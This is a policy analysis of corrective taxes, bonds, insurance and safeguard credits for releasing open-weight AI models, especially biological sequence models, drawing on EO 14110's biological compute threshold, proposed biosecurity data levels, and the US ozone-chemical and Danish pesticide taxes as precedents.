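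Because the charge depends on what a model can do, it needs no higher rate for biology or cybersecurity, and it could apply to a small model such as Evo 2. But officials would have to assess individual models, which a compute tax was supposed to avoid.

Lawmakers have made a different comparison. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than models covered by the bill. The amended RAISE Act likewise excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from something other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general-purpose model. By that standard, the developer in the example would owe $32 million whether or not an equivalent model existed. Five developers that released equivalent models would together owe $160 million for roughly $32 million of added harm.

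Comparing each release with existing models avoids this overcharging but leaves the problem of small risks that add up. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also raise this concern in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. A charge handles the problem better than a pass-or-fail test. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. A regulator who approves every increase that small will approve all ten. A charge of $2 million per release would collect $20 million in total, equal to the full added harm. This works only if officials can measure such small increases and every developer pays. If one developer makes a big advance without paying, later developers who match it owe nothing for that advance either.

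A developer might also argue that a competitor would soon have published something equivalent. If that would have happened within six months, the first release accounts for only about a tenth of the five-year risk, and its charge falls from $32 million to $3.2 million. The argument is fair for one developer, but if every developer can point to the others, none will pay much. The lower charge for followers also gives developers a reason to let somebody else release first, which could delay dangerous releases.

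### Why the developer has to pay at release

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because other people then hold copies. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. A repaired version published later protects only the people who choose to install it. SB 1047's drafters accepted this loss of control, since the bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control.

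The government could collect the charge gradually as people download the model, but downloads are a poor measure of use. One company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, and a single download can supply any number of copies through other websites. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can also remove the safeguards and publish the result for users who couldn't have done so. Developers can embed hidden signals that help trace modified versions, but these signals are harder to preserve once other people control the weights.

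Arc counted about 188,000 downloads of Evo 2 across two websites. Spreading a $32 million charge over those downloads would add about $170 to each, which would give users a reason to get the file for free from a site that doesn't count downloads.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. A charge on the developer would be most useful just before publication, when the developer still has something to gain by paying.

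### Fees, bonds, insurance and credits

The simplest charge is a one-off fee, here $32 million, due before the weights go online. It works even if nobody can later prove which model a criminal used. But the fee is only as accurate as the first estimate of the added risk. If the risk turns out to be ten times higher, the developer will have paid too little, and the government can no longer influence the release.

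Under a refundable bond, the developer deposits money and gets it back after a set period, say five years, if nobody has traced a catastrophe to the model. A developer who is confident in the model expects a refund, so disagreements about probability matter less. For rare catastrophes, however, the arithmetic is bad. With a bond of $500 million,

expected loss = added chance of catastrophe × bond = 0.16% × $500 million = $800,000

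If tying up the money costs the developer 4% a year, five years will cost about $100 million. More than 99% of the bond's cost is then unrelated to risk, and a developer with a harmless model would pay nearly as much. For the expected loss to reach $32 million, the developer would have to deposit the full $20 billion. The refund date is also arbitrary, because the weights remain in circulation afterwards.

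Compulsory insurance would spread the cost of a catastrophe without such a large deposit. An insurer covering the full $20 billion would need to charge a premium of $32 million plus expenses and profit. It would lose money if it underestimated the risk, so it would have a strong reason to test the model carefully. But if the policy paid out at most $1 billion, the premium before expenses and profit would be $1.6 million and would not reflect the other 95% of the damage. Insurers would also have little experience with such claims, and they could not end their exposure by recalling the model.

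Bonds and insurance both require someone to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm. An attacker may have used a merger of several models, or could have done the same harm with a different one. Such a case might be hard to win under a law like the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which attributed harm caused by an intervening person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

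Any of these could be combined with a safeguard credit, which would reduce the developer's charge to the extent that its protections survive fine-tuning. Suppose a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, and independent testers then spend a fixed budget trying to restore the missing abilities. If the filtering still removes a quarter of the added risk after their best attempt, the developer gets an $8 million credit and pays $24 million instead of $32 million.

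The credit has to depend on how well safeguards withstand this kind of attack, because cheap fine-tuning undoes many of them. Tse and colleagues warn that even these tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are.

The government could deal with that uncertainty by collecting the full $32 million at release and paying the $8 million credit two years later if the safeguard has held. Delaying the credit is practical because the developer will come forward to claim it. This seems the most workable of the options here.

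The fee would also encourage developers to release models in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access, including through an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If the fee were due only when the weights are published, a developer could use the earlier stages to find problems and reduce the estimated risk.

### Developers who have no revenue or are abroad

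The formula does not account for a developer's ability to pay. Arc is a nonprofit that gives Evo 2 away, so a $32 million bill could amount to a ban on release. Under corrective-tax theory, that outcome is acceptable when a release does more harm than good. However, a free model can do a great deal of good without earning its developer any income, so the fee would also stop some worthwhile releases. A sponsor such as Nvidia might pay instead. The law could exempt developers with little revenue, but their models could be just as harmful as those of richer developers.

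Foreign developers are harder to charge. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The EU's model rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Foreign providers generally have to appoint an EU representative, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. This gives the EU leverage over a company that sells services in Europe, but a developer that only uploads free weights may have no European sales or property to lose.

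A government could instead charge someone in its own country. The Commission treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider, rather than the website that hosts the file. A tax law could charge the website, but users could then download the file from a site in another country. It could charge businesses that use foreign models, as customs offices charge importers, but a criminal would not declare the import. Faivre and Cen say that choosing whom to tax along the AI supply chain is a general difficulty for AI taxes, and they warn that companies may seek out the jurisdiction with the lowest tax.

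Suppose a foreign developer publishes the first model of its kind and pays nothing. A domestic developer who then publishes an equivalent model owes $2 million instead of $32 million. That is the right charge for the second release, but nobody has paid for the risk that the first one added. A domestic charge would therefore achieve little if foreign developers usually released equally capable models first.

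International agreement may still be possible. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in July 2026 for more open-source AI, but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against security and controllability.

In the United States, developers might also challenge the charge in court on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. A fee that developers must pay before publishing weights could raise the same question.

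### Whether the benefits justify an exemption or a subsidy

Supporters of open weights see them as shared foundations for other people's work. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, compares them to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and critical government systems. Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies also signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

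Tse and colleagues describe the benefits in more detail. Some research on the inner workings of models requires direct access to their parameters, which an online service does not provide. Researchers with little money can build on a published model instead of training their own. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, look for flaws and simulate realistic attacks. Security teams investigating an intrusion can run a model on their own systems instead of depending on a few suppliers. Open weights also help people whom commercial services may neglect, such as speakers of less common languages and organisations that can't send their data off-site.

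Competition is another benefit. Webster describes how closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper Chinese models that customers can run and adapt themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that keeping some models closed could concentrate a large amount of power.

Many of these advocates have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Z.AI builds its reputation on publishing them. But Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, largely agrees about the benefits. His *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) calls open-weight models "a public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities, and opposes a ban.

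These arguments suggest that developers who release open weights create value they aren't paid for, which is a reason to subsidize them. Exempting them from the charge is harder to justify, because it would remove the reward for making a release safer. Suppose publishing a model brings outsiders $50 million in benefits and $32 million in expected harm, and that $5 million of data filtering would reduce the harm by $8 million. The filtering is worth doing, since it saves $3 million more than it costs. An exempt developer would lose $5 million by filtering. A developer who receives a $50 million subsidy and pays the charge would keep $18 million without filtering and $21 million with it.

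Calculating the subsidy would require the same comparison with existing models. If an equivalent model is already public, researchers can use that one, so a second release brings less new benefit, though it may still increase competition. A developer who argues for a low charge because the model adds little to what is already public therefore has a weak claim to a large subsidy.

The EU's exemption for open-source models is narrower than a tax exemption would be. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare some of the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. This is partly because publishing a model already makes it more transparent. That reasoning doesn't extend to a corrective charge, because transparency doesn't compensate for the harm the charge covers.

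Most open-weight models probably add so little risk that the charge would round to zero, and assessing each of them fully would waste money. Tse and colleagues recommend simpler checks for general-purpose models well below the frontier. That shortcut is less suitable for biology, where a model can be small by general standards and still be among the best at its task. Officials would need a separate test to decide which biological models need a full assessment.

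## The lower US threshold for models trained on biological sequences

Officials could apply a stricter rule to all biological models to avoid assessing each one. The United States briefly did this under President Biden. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences at a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

### What the order required

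The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model used "primarily biological sequence data". The reports had to cover current and planned training, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Both thresholds were temporary, and the Secretary of Commerce was to replace them with more carefully chosen conditions.

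The section that sets the thresholds gives no reason for the difference between them. NTI's *Risky Business* gives the usual reason, which is that narrow biological tools need less compute than chatbots, so a threshold designed for chatbots might miss them until the danger was already apparent. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that someone could use such tools to design new pathogens or toxins. These are good reasons for a lower threshold, but they don't explain why it should be 10^23 in particular.

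The general threshold affected almost nobody at first. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports no known model that had crossed it. The biological threshold covered an existing model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that it took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. But Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research developed the model, so a US reporting rule would probably not have applied to them.

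ESM3, released in June 2024 and trained with about 10^24 FLOP, seems to be the clearest American example of a model that exceeded the threshold while the order was in force. Evo 2 used about twice as much compute but came out in February 2025, a month after the order ended. The threshold was still too high to cover many capable models, including AlphaFold and the first Evo model, which were both well below it.

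The Commerce Department never made the biological threshold a lasting rule. Its proposed regulation (Federal Register, 2024) would have required quarterly notices from anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it left biological models to "a separate survey". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirements for both kinds of model (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*).

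### What "primarily" left undefined

The order did not define "primarily". The natural reading is more than half, but a developer could measure that share in documents, tokens, bytes or the compute spent on each kind of data, and the results can differ a lot. It is also unclear whether "sequence data" includes protein structures or laboratory measurements, which many biological models learn from.

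Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model for science. It was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on data that included two large collections of biological sequences. But most of the data was ordinary text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply.

A larger general model could train on far more biological data without crossing either threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the major public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences (roughly 1.4 trillion tokens). A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might use 10 trillion tokens, so all of these sequences would make up only 14% of its data. Training on them would take about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 14 times the biological threshold, but the developer would not have had to report the model.

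Fine-tuning raises the same problem. If someone fine-tunes a chatbot only on protein sequences, the fine-tuning data is entirely biological, but almost all the data used to train the finished model is text. Commerce's proposed regulation counted fine-tuning as training, but the question of which data to count did not arise because the regulation left out the biological threshold.

### What governments have done since

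US policy has since relied on other measures. Executive Order 14292 and the policy that followed it prohibit federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes this policy and a new oversight system for other life-science research. Both apply to research projects and set no compute threshold for models.

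An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review of highly capable models before release. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a model qualifies by meeting certain benchmarks, which the government may classify and never publish. A biological model trained with very little compute could in principle qualify, but its developer might not be able to find out in advance whether it does. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* argues that a very small number of biological models pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems and deserve federal evaluation.

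The European Union has no separate threshold for biology. Its presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP and covers only general-purpose models, and Pannu and colleagues note that the AI Act excludes models used exclusively for scientific research. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 could still qualify. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks, wording the paper finds ambiguous for biological models. ESM3 can do many different tasks, but they all involve proteins, so whether it counts as general-purpose depends on how broad the range must be. Its training compute is a tenth of the threshold, so the argument that it poses systemic risk has to rest on its capabilities.

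China regulates the research more directly. Its 2021 Biosecurity Law requires biotechnology developers to classify their work by risk, and a 2025 amendment to its Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI safety, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). The survey also mentions a US bill that would require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

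### Turning the threshold into a tax rate

A government could use the gap between the two thresholds to set a *rate multiplier*, the factor by which a category's tax rate exceeds the ordinary rate. Suppose a biological model trained with 10^23 FLOP and a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP each have an expected harm of $100 million. At the example rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the general model owes $100 million and the biological model owes $100,000. The multiplier that corrects this is

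multiplier = (harm of biological model ÷ harm of general model) × (compute of general model ÷ compute of biological model)

The harms are equal, so the first ratio is 1. The second is 10^26 ÷ 10^23, so the multiplier is 1,000. The multiplier is 100,000 for an equally harmful fine-tuned copy that took 10^21 FLOP.

The executive order only required companies to report on models at both thresholds. It did not claim that those models were equally dangerous. A report costs about the same whether the model is ten times more or less dangerous than officials expected, but a tax is directly proportional to the harm estimate. The table shows how the correct multiplier changes if the harm estimate for the low-compute model is wrong by a factor of ten.

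| True harm of the low-compute model | Multiplier for 10^23 FLOP | Multiplier for 10^21 FLOP | Error if the tax is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | 10,000 | $90 million too high |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 100,000 | None |
| $1 billion | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | $900 million too low |

If the estimate for the general model could also be wrong by a factor of ten, the correct multiplier for the biological model could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000.

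A multiplier that overstates the harm by more than about a factor of two is worse than no multiplier. In the top row, the ordinary rate would charge the biological model $100,000 for $10 million of harm, which is $9.9 million too little. The multiplier of 1,000 would charge it $90 million too much. Since the loss from a wrong tax grows roughly with the square of the error, the multiplier causes about 83 times as much loss as the ordinary rate. An underestimate is less serious, because even in the bottom row the multiplier brings the tax closer to the true harm.

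The square rule exaggerates the effect of very large overcharges, since a tax that has stopped every such model cannot stop any more. But it shows why a cautious government might choose a multiplier below its best estimate. Expert estimates of biological risk can differ by more than a factor of two, and two plausible estimates for one model earlier in this reference differed by a factor of 100.

A multiplier also applies to models well above the threshold. At 1,000 times the ordinary rate, the tax would be about $1 billion for ESM3 and $2.2 billion for Evo 2. These amounts would be right only if the expected harm from Evo 2 were 22 times that from a biological model trained with 10^23 FLOP. But evidence suggests that compute is a poor guide to danger among biological models.

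### Categories by intended use

Whatever the size of the multiplier, lawmakers have to decide which models it applies to. One option is to ask developers what each model is for. They can answer before training starts, and nobody has to inspect the training data.

Pannu and colleagues explain that biosecurity experts have long recommended judging a laboratory experiment by what the scientists intend, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, rather than by whether the pathogen is on a list. This works for an experiment because the people who state the purpose also do the work. But a developer who releases a model does not control what other people do with it, and the developer's own plans may change. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures, then adapted it to judge whether mutations disrupt a protein's function. The software that proposed nerve agents was intended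 for drug discovery.

A tax law that relies on intended use can also exempt the wrong models. Nearly every biological model is for scientific research, so a research exclusion like the EU's could exempt most of the models that the higher rate was meant to reach.

### Categories by share of training data

Executive Order 14110 based its lower threshold on the type of training data, which developers can document and auditors can check. But a tax that used the same all-or-nothing category would jump sharply at the cutoff. With a multiplier of 1,000, the developer of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would owe $10 million if 49% of the data was biological and $10 billion if 51% was. The developer could avoid the higher rate by adding ordinary text.

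A blended rate would remove the jump by applying the multiplier only to the compute spent on biological data. If b is the biological share of the compute and m is the multiplier, then

tax = rate × FLOP × (1 − b + m × b)

The tax on the model trained on every known protein, which has a biological share of 14%, would be about $1.4 billion. Nobody would have to define "primarily", and developers would no longer benefit from adding text to the training data.

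Under this formula, with a multiplier of 1,000, a biological share of only 0.1% doubles the tax. The developer of a chatbot trained with 10^26 FLOP would owe an extra $100 million if one token in a thousand came from a sequence database. The developer would probably remove the sequences. That would be sensible if they were dangerous, but most are not. In UniProtKB, a major protein database, 97% of the entries come from cellular organisms and only 2% from viruses, by Epoch AI's count, and only some of those viruses cause disease.

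### A proposal to tax training data

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, proposes taxing data directly. Sammet and Wale wrote it for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In its simplest form, their tax is

tax = data-type factor × parameters × bytes of new training data

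A developer who continues training an existing model pays tax on the added data, so splitting a large run into small ones does not lower the tax. An exemption threshold would leave small models untaxed.

This is close to a compute tax with rate multipliers, because parameters times data is nearly proportional to training compute and the data-type factor acts as a multiplier. The main difference is that it measures data in bytes, which causes problems.

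Sammet and Wale set the factor so that the tax on ChatGPT, which they describe as having 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, would be $1 billion. With the same factor, and one byte for each letter of DNA, the tax on Evo 2 would be about $47 million. Yet Evo 2 took roughly seven times as much computation to train as GPT-3, the model they appear to be describing. Forty-five terabytes is well over 100 bytes for each token in GPT-3's training run, far more than a token of text occupies, so the figure presumably includes text that the developers discarded before training. The number of bytes also depends on how the data is stored. Each of DNA's four letters fits into a quarter of a byte, so compressing the file would cut the tax on Evo 2 to about $12 million.

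The proposal also treats biology in the opposite way from the executive order. Sammet and Wale want to slow general AI and leave narrow models alone, and they name genomics as a field that a simple tax on data would hurt unfairly. Their example of a narrow model, a skin cancer detector, would owe almost nothing. A government would therefore have to decide which risk the tax is for before choosing a factor for DNA, because concern about AGI favors a low factor and concern about pandemics favors a high one.

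One commenter preferred permits to a corrective tax on AI, arguing that such taxes suit pollution because millions of drivers each do a little harm, whereas perhaps five to twenty companies could meaningfully advance AI. This objection is weaker for biology, where universities produce most of the models and a permit office would have hundreds of applicants. Another commenter pointed out that developers could avoid the tax by renting servers in a country without it, which applies equally to biology.

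### Categories by the hazard of particular datasets

A tax could instead single out the small part of biological data that is most useful for causing harm. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a classification that could be used for this, with five *biosecurity data levels* (BDLs). The classification was designed to control access to data, and the paper does not discuss taxes.

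| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accredited users only |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use |
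| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | Pre-screening |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0. Researchers would use data from the top two levels inside *trusted research environments*, secure computer systems where they can run programs on the data but take out only results that have been checked. Operators would not let researchers take out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England and the United States already use similar systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

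Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike many earlier US biosafety policies, the rules would cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants.

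The case for controlling data is that producing it takes money and laboratory skill, while computing power and programming help are increasingly easy to get. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological tools will keep relying on patterns learned from large datasets.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this more generally as support for data controls to prevent uses such as bioweapons development, so the endorsement does not show agreement on these five levels.

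The proposal covers only newly created data. Most viral protein sequences are already public, so it would not have stopped anyone from undoing the filters on the protein models described earlier. The proposal also assumes that, to acquire the most worrying abilities, a model needs laboratory measurements of how viruses behave as well as their sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses survive and reproduce. If future models can do much more from sequences, the levels will need revision.

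Data access controls might also slow the response to a new disease, a possibility raised in the March 2026 post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help only if officials acted quickly, and they may not know in the first weeks how serious an outbreak is.

The definitions are also still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older US policies for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, but they use the same phrase to define the levels. They expect the Board to replace it with specific lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Pannu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the data levels, warn, however, that pathogen lists are hard to adapt to new technology and can create a false sense of security.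 They would rather test what an AI model can do. A tax on training would be due before those tests could be run, so it would have to depend on the data.

### What a tax based on data levels would charge

The multipliers for the five levels could be 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, much as some environmental taxes give more harmful chemicals a higher weight. The compute spent on data at each level would be multiplied by that level's multiplier, and the tax would be the sum of the results. Developers of models trained only on data from plants and bacteria would pay the ordinary rate, and developers could reduce their tax by leaving out hazardous data.

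But the most hazardous datasets may be very small. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on one million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, so the tax would be 24 cents at the ordinary rate and $2,400 at the BDL-4 rate. If access to that dataset created $100 million of expected harm, the multiplier would have to be about 400 million for the tax to match that harm. The amount of compute would then barely matter, and the government might as well charge a fixed fee for using the dataset.

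The access system would at least make such a tax easier to collect. Today, a tax office would have to rely on a developer's own account of what was in the training data. Logs from a trusted research environment would record who trained on which dataset, and when.

### When a tax becomes regulation by category

In this report's conclusion, a differentiated tax counts as having become regulation by category if officials' classification of a model affects what developers do more than the price does.

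One way to apply the test is to change the rate and the classification separately. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would earn its developer $50 million before tax. If it is classified as a general model, the developer owes $10 million and would still train it if the rate tripled. If it is classified as a biological model with a multiplier of 1,000, the developer owes $10 billion and would cancel it even if the government cut that bill by 99%, to $100 million. The decision depends on the classification even when the rate changes a lot, so the tax works like a ban on models that officials call biological.

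With a multiplier of 2, the model would owe $20 million if labeled biological, and the developer would train it under either label. That tax passes the test but does little to correct a thousandfold undercharge. The larger the gap between a model's compute and its danger, the larger the multiplier has to be, and the more the label changes the tax.

A tax on hazardous data can do better if developers can adjust how much of it they use. Suppose training the same model uses 10^21 FLOP on BDL-4 data, which adds $10 million to its tax. Using half as much of that data saves $5 million, so the developer has a reason to keep only the data that is worth its cost. Officials still choose the data's level, and moving it to BDL-3 would cut the charge to $1 million. At either level, the developer would still train the model, but the tax would affect how it did so.

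A training-compute tax can influence developers only if they can get the data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose requiring researchers to get approval for each use of BDL-3 data. A refusal would stop the training whatever the tax was, so the tax could influence only approved projects.

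## The US tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

Since 1990, the United States has taxed some industrial chemicals at rates that depend on how much damage a pound of each does to the ozone layer. The taxed chemicals include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids, and halons, which put out fires. When these chemicals escape, they drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. This corrective tax has a separate multiplier for each chemical, like the rate multipliers a government might use for AI models.

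### The formula and its exceptions

Companies that make or import the chemicals owe

tax = pounds × base rate × ozone-depletion factor

The factor compares how much ozone a pound of the chemical destroys with how much a pound of CFC-11 does. *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, Boroshok's article for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), explains that the factors came from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on protecting the ozone layer. The IRS therefore did not have to measure how harmful each chemical was.

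In 1993, the base rate was $3.35 a pound. CFC-12, the usual coolant in car air conditioners, has a factor of 1.0, and CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, has a factor of 0.8. For 1,000 pounds of each, the tax was

CFC-12: 1,000 × $3.35 × 1.0 = $3,350

CFC-113: 1,000 × $3.35 × 0.8 = $2,680

Congress raised the base rate from $1.37 in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of tax* adds 45 cents for each year after 1995, so the rate is $19.30 in 2026.

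The tax rates did not always match the harm each chemical did to the ozone layer. Halon-1301, which protects aircraft and military vehicles from fire, has an ozone-depletion factor of 10, the highest on the list. Under the full formula, the tax on it would have been $33.50 a pound in 1993. But Congress was phasing in the tax on halons, so the actual rate was 25 cents, one of the lowest on the list. The rate rose to $43.50 when the full formula took effect a year later.

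Some rates depended on how the buyer used the chemical. In 1993, the tax on CFCs for rigid foam insulation was about 25 cents a pound, less than a tenth of the ordinary rate for CFC-11. A discount that large gives buyers a reason to misdescribe their purchases, a problem that became serious with American tobacco in 2009. The rate for CFCs used in asthma inhalers was $1.67 a pound, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions and special rules* now exempts them completely.

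Recycled chemicals are exempt too, as are chemicals that a factory entirely consumes in making something else, since these never reach the ozone layer. Exporters could sell limited amounts tax-free, which Boroshok says was partly to stop countries outside the treaty from building their own CFC factories. Congress also left out 33 substitutes called HCFCs. Those with published ozone-depletion factors ranged from 0.02 to 0.12, so manufacturers who switched to them did far less damage and paid no tax.

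### Imported goods and existing stocks

A tax on American chemicals alone would have favoured foreign factories that used the same chemicals untaxed. Congress therefore also taxed imported products made with the chemicals, even if none remained in the product. The IRS published a table listing how many pounds of each chemical went into making hundreds of products, based on the most common American production method. The table listed 0.0357 pounds of CFC-113 for a laptop, because manufacturers used the solvent to clean its circuits. In 1993, the tax was about 10 cents on a laptop and about $74 on a large computer worth more than $100,000.

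An importer could pay less by proving that the foreign factory used less of the chemical. For a product that wasn't in the table, the importer owed 1% of the product's value unless the importer could document a lower figure. A *de minimis exemption*, a rule that frees taxpayers or activities below a set size, covered products if the tax, calculated at $1 a pound, was no more than 0.1% of the importer's cost. Refrigeration equipment, foams, aerosols and electronics did not qualify, presumably because they accounted for so much of the chemicals' use.

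The tax raised $757 million in 1993, including $80 million from imports. The IRS kept enforcing the tax on imports long after the United States had stopped making most of the chemicals, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS Taking Firm Approach to Ozone-Depleting Chemical Excise Tax Compliance* (2010).

Congress also anticipated that dealers would buy stock before each increase. Every January, dealers and manufacturers holding the chemicals owed the difference between the old and new rates, so buying early saved them nothing. For CFC-12 in 1993, the difference was $1.68 a pound.

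### Separating the tax from the treaty

In the early 1990s, prices rose, production fell, and buyers switched to substitutes or recycled what they had. Tax revenue grew by about 30% between 1992 and 1993 while the base rate doubled, which suggests that the taxed quantity fell by about a third. This estimate is rough because the two years' figures come from different IRS records and some special rates barely changed. ILSR, a US research and advocacy group, puts revenue at over $1 billion in 1994. In 1995, revenue was about $515 million, even though the rate had risen again.

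The tax was only one of the causes. The Montreal Protocol limited how much of each chemical countries could produce and consume, and later amendments tightened the limits. American rules required companies to stop making new CFCs by January 1996. A limit on quantity raises prices even without a tax, because buyers compete for the smaller supply.

Economists disagreed about how much the tax added. Boroshok describes one view on which it raised prices enough to cut use further than the treaty required. On the other view, it mainly took profits that producers would have made from the shortage. Either can be right, depending on how the tax compares with those profits:

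price to buyers = the higher of (price set by the quota) and (production cost + tax)

Under the quota, the price settles where buyers want exactly as much as the quota allows. Suppose a pound costs $1 to make and the quota is so tight that buyers will pay $5. The table uses the actual base tax rates for 1993 and 1995.

| Tax per pound | Price to buyers | Producer's extra profit | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|
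| None | $5.00 | $4.00 | The full quota |
| $3.35 | $5.00 | $0.65 | The full quota |
| $5.35 | $6.35 | None | Less than the quota |

In the middle row, the tax raises money without protecting any ozone. It cuts use only in the last row. An economist would need a given year's production, quota and costs to know which row describes it. They couldn't tell from the timing alone, because Congress doubled the base rate just as President George H. W. Bush was speeding up the phase-out. ILSR credits both the tax and the production limits.

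The US tax is therefore good evidence that a tax office can run a hazard-weighted tax, including on imports, but weaker evidence that such a tax reduces harm by itself. Denmark's pesticide tax is a better test of whether it does, because Denmark had no quota on total pesticide use.

### Denmark's pesticide tax

Before 2013, Denmark taxed pesticides as a percentage of their price. Nielsen, in *The Danish Pesticide Tax*, gives the rates as 54% for insecticides and 33% for weedkillers and fungicides. Price was a poor tax base because newer and less harmful products often cost more. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Analysis Green charges* describes how the tax was higher on these products than on older, cheaper and more hazardous ones.

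The tax that replaced it in July 2013 depends on each product's *load*. The load is a score for its risk to human health, its toxicity to wildlife, and how it behaves in the environment, such as whether it persists. For a product that is all active ingredient, the original rates were

tax per kilogram = 50 kroner + 107 kroner × total load

A product with a load of 0.5 would owe about 104 kroner a kilogram, and one with a load of 3 would owe 371. In 2023, the government cut the fixed part to 20 kroner and raised the load rate to 140, so the two products would now owe 90 and 440 kroner.

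Weight alone is a poor guide to a pesticide's harm. *Bekæmpelsesmiddelstatistik 2024* (Miljøstyrelsen, 2026), the Danish environment agency's annual pesticide statistics, reports that the insecticide lambda-cyhalothrin made up 0.1% of the weight of active ingredients sold in 2024 but 14.9% of the environmental load. The weedkiller glyphosate made up 41.6% of the weight and 11.4% of the load. A tax on kilograms would barely affect the insecticide, just as a compute tax barely affects a small biological model. The load score corrects for this because people have measured how much the substances differ in harm.

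The agency tracks the total load of pesticides that farms buy and use, divided by a fixed area of farmland. The figures for use follow the harvest year, so 2014 in the table means August 2013 to July 2014.

| Year | Load of pesticides sold | Load of pesticides used |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3.02 | 2.94 |
| 2012 | 5.00 | 2.44 |
| 2014 | 1.47 | 2.41 |
| 2016 | 1.40 | 2.17 |
| 2021 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| 2022 | 2.37 | 1.53 |
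| 2024 | 1.72 | 1.67 |

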